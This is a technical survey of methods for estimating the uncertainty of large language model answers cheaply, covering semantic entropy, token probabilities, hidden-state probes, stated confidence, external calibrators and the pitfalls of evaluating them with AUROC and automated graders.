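# Estimating the uncertainty of large language models cheaply and at scale

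## What an uncertainty score must do, what it costs and how it is judged

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers users' questions. Its wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones, so a reader may not notice the errors. Uncertainty estimation assigns each answer a number, the uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A hospital or law firm can then have a person check the answers with high scores.

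In April 2025, ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop in Singapore called *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models*. The workshop's published call opened with the question of how to create "scalable and computationally efficient methods for estimating uncertainty in large language models" (ICLR, 2025). Cost matters because a service that handles millions of questions a day pays for every extra run of its model.

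### The score that comes free

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of its network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes in sequence. Reading a question is faster because all its tokens can go through in a single pass.

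These probabilities already give a score. Write *x* for the question and *s* for the answer, with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The sequence log-probability is the sum

log P(*s* | *x*) = Σᵢ log P(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

and with its sign flipped it serves as an uncertainty score. Its weakness is length. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A two-token answer then has probability 0.81 and log-probability −0.21, while a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and log-probability −1.05. The longer answer looks five times as uncertain, though none of its tokens was less probable. The length-normalised form divides the sum by *n*, which gives −0.105 for both.

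Whether to divide by length is disputed. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that dividing assumes long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Where the right answer is a word or two, as in trivia, a long answer may well be a bad sign, and normalising discards that information. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) normalises anyway, citing some empirical success but little theory. In later tests reported in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), normalising made results worse in practically every setting except the detection of deliberately scrambled input.

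### Errors that change and errors that repeat

A language model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on another run of the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to define a confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

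Asking a model the same question several times exposes confabulations, because the answers disagree, but misses repeated errors, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. The sequence log-probability also misses these errors, since a well-learned mistake gets a high probability. To catch them, a method needs other information, such as labelled examples of earlier errors.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, so it can miss errors that a model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on labelled errors, which could in principle learn to detect both consistent errors and confabulations, whose content varies between answers. Semantic entropy still predicted mistakes better, and they infer that confabulations make up a principal part of real errors. This inference is a little hasty, because the classifier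 was a logistic regression trained on 400 questions per dataset and may have been weak. The models were also LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answering without any source text, so the result is little evidence about the mix of errors in a model of late 2026.

### Access, computation and waiting

Some scores can't be computed because the model's provider doesn't expose the data they need. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods it surveys into black-box methods, which need only the model's text, and white-box methods, which need token probabilities, parameters or hidden states (the lists of numbers inside the model that represent the text at a given token and layer). Customers of a commercial model sometimes get token probabilities but not parameters or hidden states. Providers can also change what they expose. GPT-4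 exposed no probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published. Two years later, *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reported that recent closed models increasingly hide them.

By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion operations to process a 500-token question and generate a 200-token answer. The table shows how much computation four kinds of score add. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, and an external calibrator is a separate model trained to predict whether another model's answer is correct. The smallest calibrator that Hayes and colleagues released has 0.8 billion parameters.

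| Score | Extra work | Extra operations, roughly | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Add 200 numbers | 200 | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | One dot product | 8,000 | Hidden states |
| External calibrator | One pass over 700 tokens | 1 trillion | Text |
| Ten extra samples | 2,000 generation steps | 32 trillion | Text |

The figure for samples assumes that the software processes the question once and reuses the result. If it processes the question again for each sample, generating the ten samples takes ten times as much compute as the original answer. The samples must also be compared with each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 runs of a smaller model. Kuhn and colleagues found that this took little compute compared with generating the answers, but the difference is smaller with 200-token answers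 because each check involves two long texts.

Some methods also need compute for training. Ou and colleagues rate the resource consumption of every method that needs fine-tuning or full training as high, and that of semantic entropy as medium. That ordering is fair for someone scoring a few thousand answers, but it reverses at scale, because a method is trained only once while semantic entropy requires sampling for every question. Hayes and colleagues trained their main calibrator in two to three hours on four GPUs. Getting the 32,419 graded answers it learned from was probably more expensive.

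How long the user waits depends on when the extra computation can run, as well as on how much there is. The ten samples can run in parallel with the main answer, so the user waits only for the slowest of the eleven. The samples still use computing capacity that could have served other customers. An external calibrator cannot start until the answer is complete, but then it needs a single pass.

Sampling takes much more computation when models reason at length before answering. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 200-token answer, ten samples take 52,000 steps instead of 2,000, and the wait lasts as long as the longest reasoning trace. Ou and colleagues note that different plausible lines of reasoning can lead to different answers. Keeping the first trace and resampling only the final answer would reduce the computation but miss this variation.

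### Ranking and calibration

The most common measure of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Suppose three right answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.4 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one gives 1.

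AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero at best. It sorts answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated probability and the actual share of right answers in each bin.

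A score can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a score that assigns 70% to every answer has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Hayes and colleagues got a result close to this with real data when they took the confidence that models stated in words and corrected it with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. The ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.009, but the AUROC was still only 0.644. Their external calibrator had a worse ECE, 0.107, and a far better AUROC, 0.863. Conversely, in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331.

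When choosing a method, bad ranking matters more than bad calibration, because labelled examples can fix calibration afterwards. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of models that describe another model's hidden states in words, explains that rescaling the scores cannot change their order. Isotonic regression is a partial exception. It never swaps two scores but can tie them, and AUROC counts a tie as half a pair, which probably explains why the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.610 to 0.644. Kuhn and colleagues had another reason for preferring AUROC. A model assigns probabilities to particular wordings, so the probability of a correct answer would be a sum over every possible way of phrasing it. That objection does not apply to a calibrator, which outputs a probability of correctness directly.

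Both measures require a sample with enough errors, and good models make few. In the rheumatology study, four errors per language were too few to judge a model's ranking. Hayes and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which strong models get between 20% and 80% right, so their AUROC comes from harder questions than most users ask. Someone whose model is right 98% of the time would have to grade about 5,000 answers to collect 100 mistakes.

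### When the labels are wrong

Computing AUROC also requires knowing which answers were wrong. There are often thousands of free-form answers, so a program grades them against reference answers. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of each text that the sequence makes up. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails. The wrong answer "The capital of France is Rome" scores 0.83 and passes if the reference is "The capital of France is Paris".

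Kuhn and colleagues report that their results held under exact matching and a second overlap measure. Measuring overlap did not work for sentence-length answers, so Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the reference, though many other researchers kept using the overlap measure ROUGE.

How much this matters depends on the kind of grading error. Random mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that flipping a share *p* of labels at random changes a true AUROC of *A* to *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the better method still scores higher. The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. When 90% of answers are right and 10% of labels are flipped, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and 0.80 drops to about 0.65.

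Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading mistakes distort an evaluation more when the uncertainty score shares them. Their main example is answer length. A long answer gets a low sequence probability and a low ROUGE-L score, so the uncertainty score appears to have predicted an error that may not exist. They tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets with seven grading methods, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grading method. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with proper methods under word-overlap grading but came last under a language-model judge. Four annotators also each checked 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other grading methods did.

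*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the inflation for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The largest fall was in the AUROC of perplexity, which is another form of the length-normalised log-probability. On Mistral's answers to real Google queries, it was 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under a GPT-4o-mini judge. This is a 31% drop, though the abstract reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less on the same answers, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed on average (0.715 against 0.725), so the inflation is not universal. It is easy to produce, however. No answer of more than 100 tokens passed the 0.3 ROUGE threshold, whether right or wrong, and repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

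The two studies disagree about how well answer length works as an uncertainty score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length still did fairly well when the judge graded the answers. The average length of ten samples scored 0.713 on Mistral, against 0.732 for semantic entropy, and 0.721 against 0.773 on Llama. Wrong answers from these models did tend to be longer. A new method should at least outperform answer length, and many papers never made the comparison.

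Language-model judges grade answers better than ROUGE does, but they have problems too. *The Illusion of Progress* compared both with human judgments on 200 answers and found an agreement score of 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two conflicted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge may share biases with an uncertainty score that the same model helps to compute. The choice of grader can also make a method look better than it is. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each method, the score that uses only the least probable token ranked in the top three in 50% of cases, up from 12.5%.

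They also measured how much an AUROC varies with the judge. With a single judge, the standard deviation reached 0.04, or about 0.08 either way at 95% confidence. Using four judges halves the standard deviation, and going beyond about ten calls reduces it little further. Code with unit tests doesn't have this problem because the tests show whether an answer works. For other tasks, a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 under one judge is not a reason to prefer one uncertainty score to another.

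## Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

A model may answer "Paris" on one run and "It's Paris" on the next. These answers mean the same thing, so the difference in wording should not affect an uncertainty score. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly the model's probability spreads over the groups.

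### The procedure

The software first samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities. They generated a separate answer, the one they wanted to score, at a temperature of 0.1, where the software nearly always picks the most probable token.

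Next, the software groups answers that entail each other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. The check has to include the question, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only when it answers "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They checked its groupings against 300 hand-labelled answers and found them 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 instead.

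The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* and takes the entropy of the totals:

P(*c* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*), summed over the answers *s* in group *c*

SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) log P(*c* | *x*), summed over the groups

The entropy is zero when one group has all the probability and highest when all groups are equally likely. A few samples cover only some of the answers the model could write, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1.

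Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", nothing would merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

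With black-box access there are no token probabilities to add up. Discrete semantic entropy uses each group's share of the samples instead. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the full one. But it is coarse when there are few samples. With two samples, every question scores either 0 or 0.69. A small sample also misses some of the meanings the model could have produced, so the score tends to be too low, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* confirms. Kunitomo-Jacquin et al. (2026) propose a variant that explicitly accounts for those unseen answers, and report significantly better uncertainty estimates.

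### The founding studies

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models, an early open family, with up to 30 billion parameters. At that size, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the groups of answers with the same meaning worked nearly as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79, but much worse on CoQA, at 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 3.89 groups when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

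The larger study by Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five question sets. Across the 30 pairs, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and it stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Naive entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, averaged 0.691. The classifier trained on hidden states averaged 0.687, and it did even worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

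P(True), the other competing method, reached 0.698. The model is given a prompt that lists the sampled answers and then its best answer, and is asked to judge whether that best answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true". Farquhar and colleagues included up to 20 graded examples in the prompt. P(True) needs the same samples as semantic entropy plus another pass over a long prompt, so it doesn't save computation.

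These results are out of date, the ranking of P(True) probably most of all. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) retested it on four question sets in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. With Llama 2 7B, it scored below 0.5 on all of them. With Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, it came within 0.05 of five-sample discrete semantic entropy on every set and reached 0.843 on arithmetic word problems.

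Longer answers need a different procedure. Biographies of the same person include different facts in different orders, so almost no two would entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but few other biographies online. Software split the texts into 150 factual claims, which the researchers labelled true or false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the software computed discrete semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim, then averaged over the questions. This score distinguished false claims from true ones better than either an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The procedure takes a lot of computation, because a biography contained about seven claims and even one question per claim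 means more than 20 extra answers.

### Getting by with fewer samples

Hayes and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as normal generation. Comparing the answers adds to this. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the software usually doesn't have to compare them all. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, so it only has to compare each new answer with one answer from each group that shares a meaning. Ten answers that fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 take between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on their order, while ten answers that all differ in meaning take the full 45.

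Reducing the number of samples saves more. Discrete semantic entropy is zero whether two samples agree or ten do, although ten are much better evidence. Ciosek and colleagues correct this with a Bayesian estimate, which treats the entropy as an unknown quantity and narrows it down with each sample. They start from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of expressing belief about how probability divides among *K* possible outcomes, here the meanings. Once meaning *j* has turned up *c*ⱼ times, the belief is

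Dirichlet(α + *c*₁, …, α + *c*_K)

where α sets the weight of the starting assumption. Every possible division of the probability has its own entropy, so the belief implies an average entropy and a variance. With two possible meanings and α = 1, for instance, the average is 0.46 after two samples that agree and 0.25 after ten.

Token probabilities narrow the estimate further. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings combined, so the method rules out any division of probability among meanings that breaks this limit. If the first answer drawn has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is certainly low, and one sample may be enough. The number of possible meanings is also unknown, so the method estimates a distribution for it from 200 prompts sampled in advance.

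Sampling stops once the variance falls below a chosen level, so harder questions get more samples. The published pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round. In tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small, the method needed on average 59% as many samples as earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. It helped most when there were very few samples. On Llama 2's trivia answers, its AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for the discrete version, and 0.763 with five, against 0.734.

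One drawback of this saving is that the good results depend on token probabilities, which rules out black-box access. Another is that the software has to check each sample before deciding whether to draw the next, so the samples can't all run in parallel, and a hard question can take longer than with ten samples at once.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on sampled answers to predict the distribution of meanings from the question alone. The sampling happens during training, so a user's question needs no extra samples, and the uncertainty score is ready before the main model writes its first token.

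### Sampling from reasoning models

Sampling takes far more compute with reasoning models, but comparing the samples is often easier because many reasoning benchmarks have numbers or multiple-choice letters as answers. Software can compare these exactly, without an entailment model. The usual score is self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested self-consistency on 17 sets of questions, using three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and took a plain average of this number and self-consistency. The average with two samples beat either signal alone with eight.

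| AUROC | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

The lead in mathematics is shaky because one of its three question sets has only 60 problems. The other two are more reliable. Using two samples roughly doubles the compute needed for generation, instead of multiplying it by eight, because one of them can be the answer shown to the user. The method also works with black-box access.

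Stated confidence probably does well here because the models reason first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Forcing the model to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions.

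It takes less compute to keep the first trace and ask only for the answer again. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) appends the words "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning and lets the model write a few more tokens. On five sets of mathematics problems, the second answer matched the first for 87.6% of right answers and 24.7% of wrong ones. A logistic regression trained on graded answers then combines the match, the token probabilities of the second answer, and statistics on the token probabilities along the trace.

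This scored 0.894 on average, against 0.878 for self-consistency with eight samples, and added 2% to the waiting time. Without the trace statistics, the score was only 0.834. The labelled examples alone don't explain the lead, because a regression trained on the same labels with eight samples reached 0.871. Eight samples were still slightly better on two of the five problem sets, and results outside mathematics were mixed. The method is a very good choice for someone with token probabilities and a few hundred graded answers in a mathematical domain.

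### When agreement misleads

Grouping answers by meaning can separate answers that agree. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 70B answered "1 October 1998", and its further samples gave either that date or just "1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that whether the difference matters depends on the context. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the entailment model's errors carry over into any grouping. Some later methods use degrees of similarity instead of groups.

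Errors that the model repeats in every sample are harder to detect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and reported an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but their scores overlapped too much to be useful. Repeated errors are more common on some sets of questions than on others. On their mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues counted 7,485 cases in which all eight samples agreed, and 243 of those answers (about 3%) were wrong. Unanimity was therefore a good sign that an answer was right, but self-consistency gives all 7,485 answers the same score, so it can't separate the 243 wrong ones from the rest.

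A model's answers may also vary too little to reveal its uncertainty. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* warns that models trained to follow instructions can give nearly the same answer every time even when they are uncertain, which pushes the entropy towards zero. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but also adds mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and noticed that the sampling settings made little difference.

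The worst results for sampling come from Hayes and colleagues, who tested it on hard reasoning. They drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 questions from seven difficult benchmarks. Semantic entropy scored 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.486 with 20 samples and 0.477 with 40, so drawing more samples did not fix the problem. The best of the other sampling methods scored 0.574, while their external calibrator scored 0.811 on the same answers. The same code gave 0.740 on TriviaQA, which makes a bug unlikely. Semantic entropy also did poorly on stronger models, scoring 0.479 on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.489 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

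Hayes and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may follow the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample, or the entailment model, trained on pairs of short sentences, may fail to group answers that run to several paragraphs. The scores for individual benchmarks don't settle the question, because some depend on very few correct answers. Llama got 3 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 2 of 100 on another, too few to judge any ranking.

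A comparison with Del and colleagues suggests that the grouping is part of the problem. Both teams used GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Semantic entropy over Llama's full answers scored 0.516, while self-consistency over the final choices of three reasoning models scored 0.754 with eight samples. Part of that gap must come from the models. Llama got 29% of the questions right, hardly better than picking one of four options at random, and no score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Still, Del and colleagues and Yu and colleagues show that sampling can work on hard problems when software compares only the final answers. Anyone sampling from a model that writes long solutions should extract the final answer first, and should expect much less from the method when there is no short answer to extract.

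## Scoring a single answer with token probabilities, probes and external models

### Token probabilities

The alternative to sampling is to score only the answer the user will see, and the cheapest way is to use its token probabilities.

The argument for scoring only the most likely answer is that the user wants to know whether that answer is wrong. If the model gives it a probability of 0.6 and the model's probabilities are accurate, the answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, whether the other 0.4 belongs to one rival answer or to forty. Entropy, however, rises from 0.67 with one rival to 2.15 with forty equally likely ones. The log-probability of the most likely answer depends only on the 0.6, and computing it requires no samples.

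This argument assumes that each answer has only one wording, which is rarely true. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question asking which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The wrong answer "Convex" had a sequence likelihood of 0.59. The right answer scored 0.82 when the model wrote "Concave", but only 0.59 when it wrote "Concave lens".

The argument also depends on accurate probabilities, and on hard questions they can be useless. Hayes and colleagues tested the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 700 questions on which sampling had failed. The sequence log-probability had an AUROC of 0.521, the probability of the least likely token 0.447, and the length-normalised log-probability 0.413. The last two are below 0.5, so by these two measures wrong answers tended to look more probable than right ones. They report a better AUROC, 0.610,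 for stated confidence, but they give exactly the same figure for other models on another test set, so it may not be a result for Llama.

Many closed models don't provide these numbers, and a commercial model in *Calibration Is Not Enough* exposed only its top 20 output values. These are usually enough to compute the sequence log-probability, because the chosen token is normally among them, but computing the exact entropy of the next token requires values for the whole vocabulary. When building on a closed model, it is worth checking its current documentation and keeping a text-only method as a fallback.

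### Scoring part of an answer

Scoring an answer's uncertainty may not require the whole answer. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities for each possible next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits contain information that the probabilities lose. The score therefore can't be computed if a provider returns only log-probabilities.

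Zhu and colleagues' method, Logit Magnitude, scores each token by the size of its largest positive logits. It keeps a list of the highest token scores so far, typically five or ten, and stops when no new token has entered the list for a set number of steps. The uncertainty score is the average of the list. Zhu and colleagues argue that tokens with large logits strongly influence the answer, but this doesn't explain why larger logits should mean that the answer is wrong.

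Logit Magnitude does work on some data. With Qwen3.5-4B on CoQA, its AUROC was 0.791 after an average of 16.3 tokens and 0.793 after all 19.4. On the news questions in NewsQA, it was 0.750 after 11.7 tokens and 0.751 after all 15.7, slightly below semantic entropy at 0.761. On questions about medical records, Logit Magnitude scored 0.770 and semantic entropy 0.667. With Llama 3, Logit Magnitude failed on the medical questions, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits.

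Stopping early saves only three or four tokens on answers this short. It saves nothing if the user will read the answer, because the model then has to finish writing it. The method would be more useful for abandoning long answers that start badly, but Zhu and colleagues did not test long answers.

A small network trained to predict the score from the question alone reached 0.717 on NewsQA. Such a network can send a difficult question to a stronger model before the first model starts writing. It can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, because it sees only the question.

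### Probes on hidden states

With an open model, a probe can use the hidden states, which the model computes anyway. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) uses such a probe to limit compute-intensive sampling to training.

For each training question, the model writes one answer, always choosing the most probable token, and the software stores the hidden state at one layer and one token. The model then writes ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and the software computes their discrete semantic entropy. A cut-off divides the questions into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group. The software chooses the cut-off that minimises the squared distances between the entropies and the average of their group. Finally, a logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state *h*:

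P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. After that, scoring needs no extra samples, so once the probe has scored as many questions as it was trained on, it has saved as much sampling as its training used. No one has to grade answers, either.

The hidden state can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The hidden state from the question predicted high entropy almost as well, so a service could decline a question or pass it on without generating an answer.

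Kossen and colleagues checked that the probe was responding to the model's uncertainty by adding to each trivia question a passage that contained its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

An alternative is to train the same kind of probe to predict whether each answer is correct. On familiar datasets, the two probes did about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.8 points of AUROC (0.028) in favour of the semantic entropy probe to 2.0 points against it. On datasets absent from training, the semantic entropy probe scored higher in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is good at in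 the training data, which helps little on other datasets. Semantic entropy depends only on the model, so the model's hidden states may represent it more directly.

Neither probe performed as well as full sampling. Ou and colleagues also found that sampling worked better when they compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the sampled answers are to each other, performed best overall.

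A semantic entropy probe also can't do much better than the semantic entropy it predicts. On the hard questions where Hayes and colleagues found semantic entropy no better than guessing, a probe that predicted it perfectly would do no better. A correctness probe can learn from errors that the model repeats, so it is the better choice for someone who has graded answers to the same kind of questions that users will ask. The semantic entropy probe is safer for unfamiliar questions. This advice is based on models from 2023 and 2024 with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

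Access to the parameters themselves makes another score possible. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, treat the trained parameters as one of many plausible settings and estimate how much the answer's probability would vary among them. If *g* is the gradient, which measures how the probability responds to a small change in each parameter, and Σ is the covariance of the parameters, then the variance is approximately

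*g*ᵀ Σ *g*

Computing Σ for a large language model requires its training data, so Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent. That leaves the squared length of the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. They combine it with the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the answer's tokens, where *p* is each token's probability.

Excluding the time to generate the answer, the method was 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling baselines. Averaged over four models, the combination had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, the best of the methods tested, and 0.61 on TriviaQA, where P(True) scored 0.69. But *p*(1 − *p*) alone scored 0.60 on both, so the gradient added very little to the token probabilities. Grünefeld and colleagues say that the results vary too much for the method to be reliable on individual answers.

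### Stated confidence

With black-box access, the simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. An early study from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found encouraging results when models judged whether their own answers were true. In later studies, confidence stated as a number ranged from nearly useless to excellent.

Small models are poor at stating their own confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the models' hidden states scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, so the hidden states contained useful information that the stated confidence did not convey. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence on a set of ten-option questions was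 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities.

The best results come from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). Two models stated their confidence along with their answers to 100 TriviaQA questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Measuring confidence by agreement with three further samples gave AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. One model gave just nine wrong answers and the other eight, so a single error stated with full confidence could lower the AUROC by about 0.11.

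Hayes and colleagues used many more questions, and harder ones. Raw stated confidence scored 0.610 on 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. The researchers showed each model its answer and asked for only a number between 0 and 100, which left it no room to reason about its confidence. This probably lowered the score, since the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested did much better.

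Stated confidence may also be more useful when the model is good at the task. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and the AUROC of stated confidence, but the correlation was based on only six combinations of model and question set and was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed the decision to accept or reject an answer in 4% to 9% of cases. A service that relies on stated confidence should therefore keep the prompt fixed and test it again whenever the model changes.

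### An external calibrator

Pinocchio, the external calibrator from Hayes and colleagues, is a fine-tuned open model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the name of the benchmark, the name of the answering model, the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, with the options (i) no and (ii) yes. The score compares the logits *z* of the two options:

P(correct) = exp(*z*ᵢᵢ) / (exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(*z*ᵢᵢ))

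The 32,419 training answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks. More than half were answers to questions about images, because a calibrator needs mistakes to learn from and strong models still make plenty of them on such questions. On the 1,953 test answers, Pinocchio performed much better than the other methods.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 |
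| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 |
| Answer length | 0.566 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge, without training | 0.532 |

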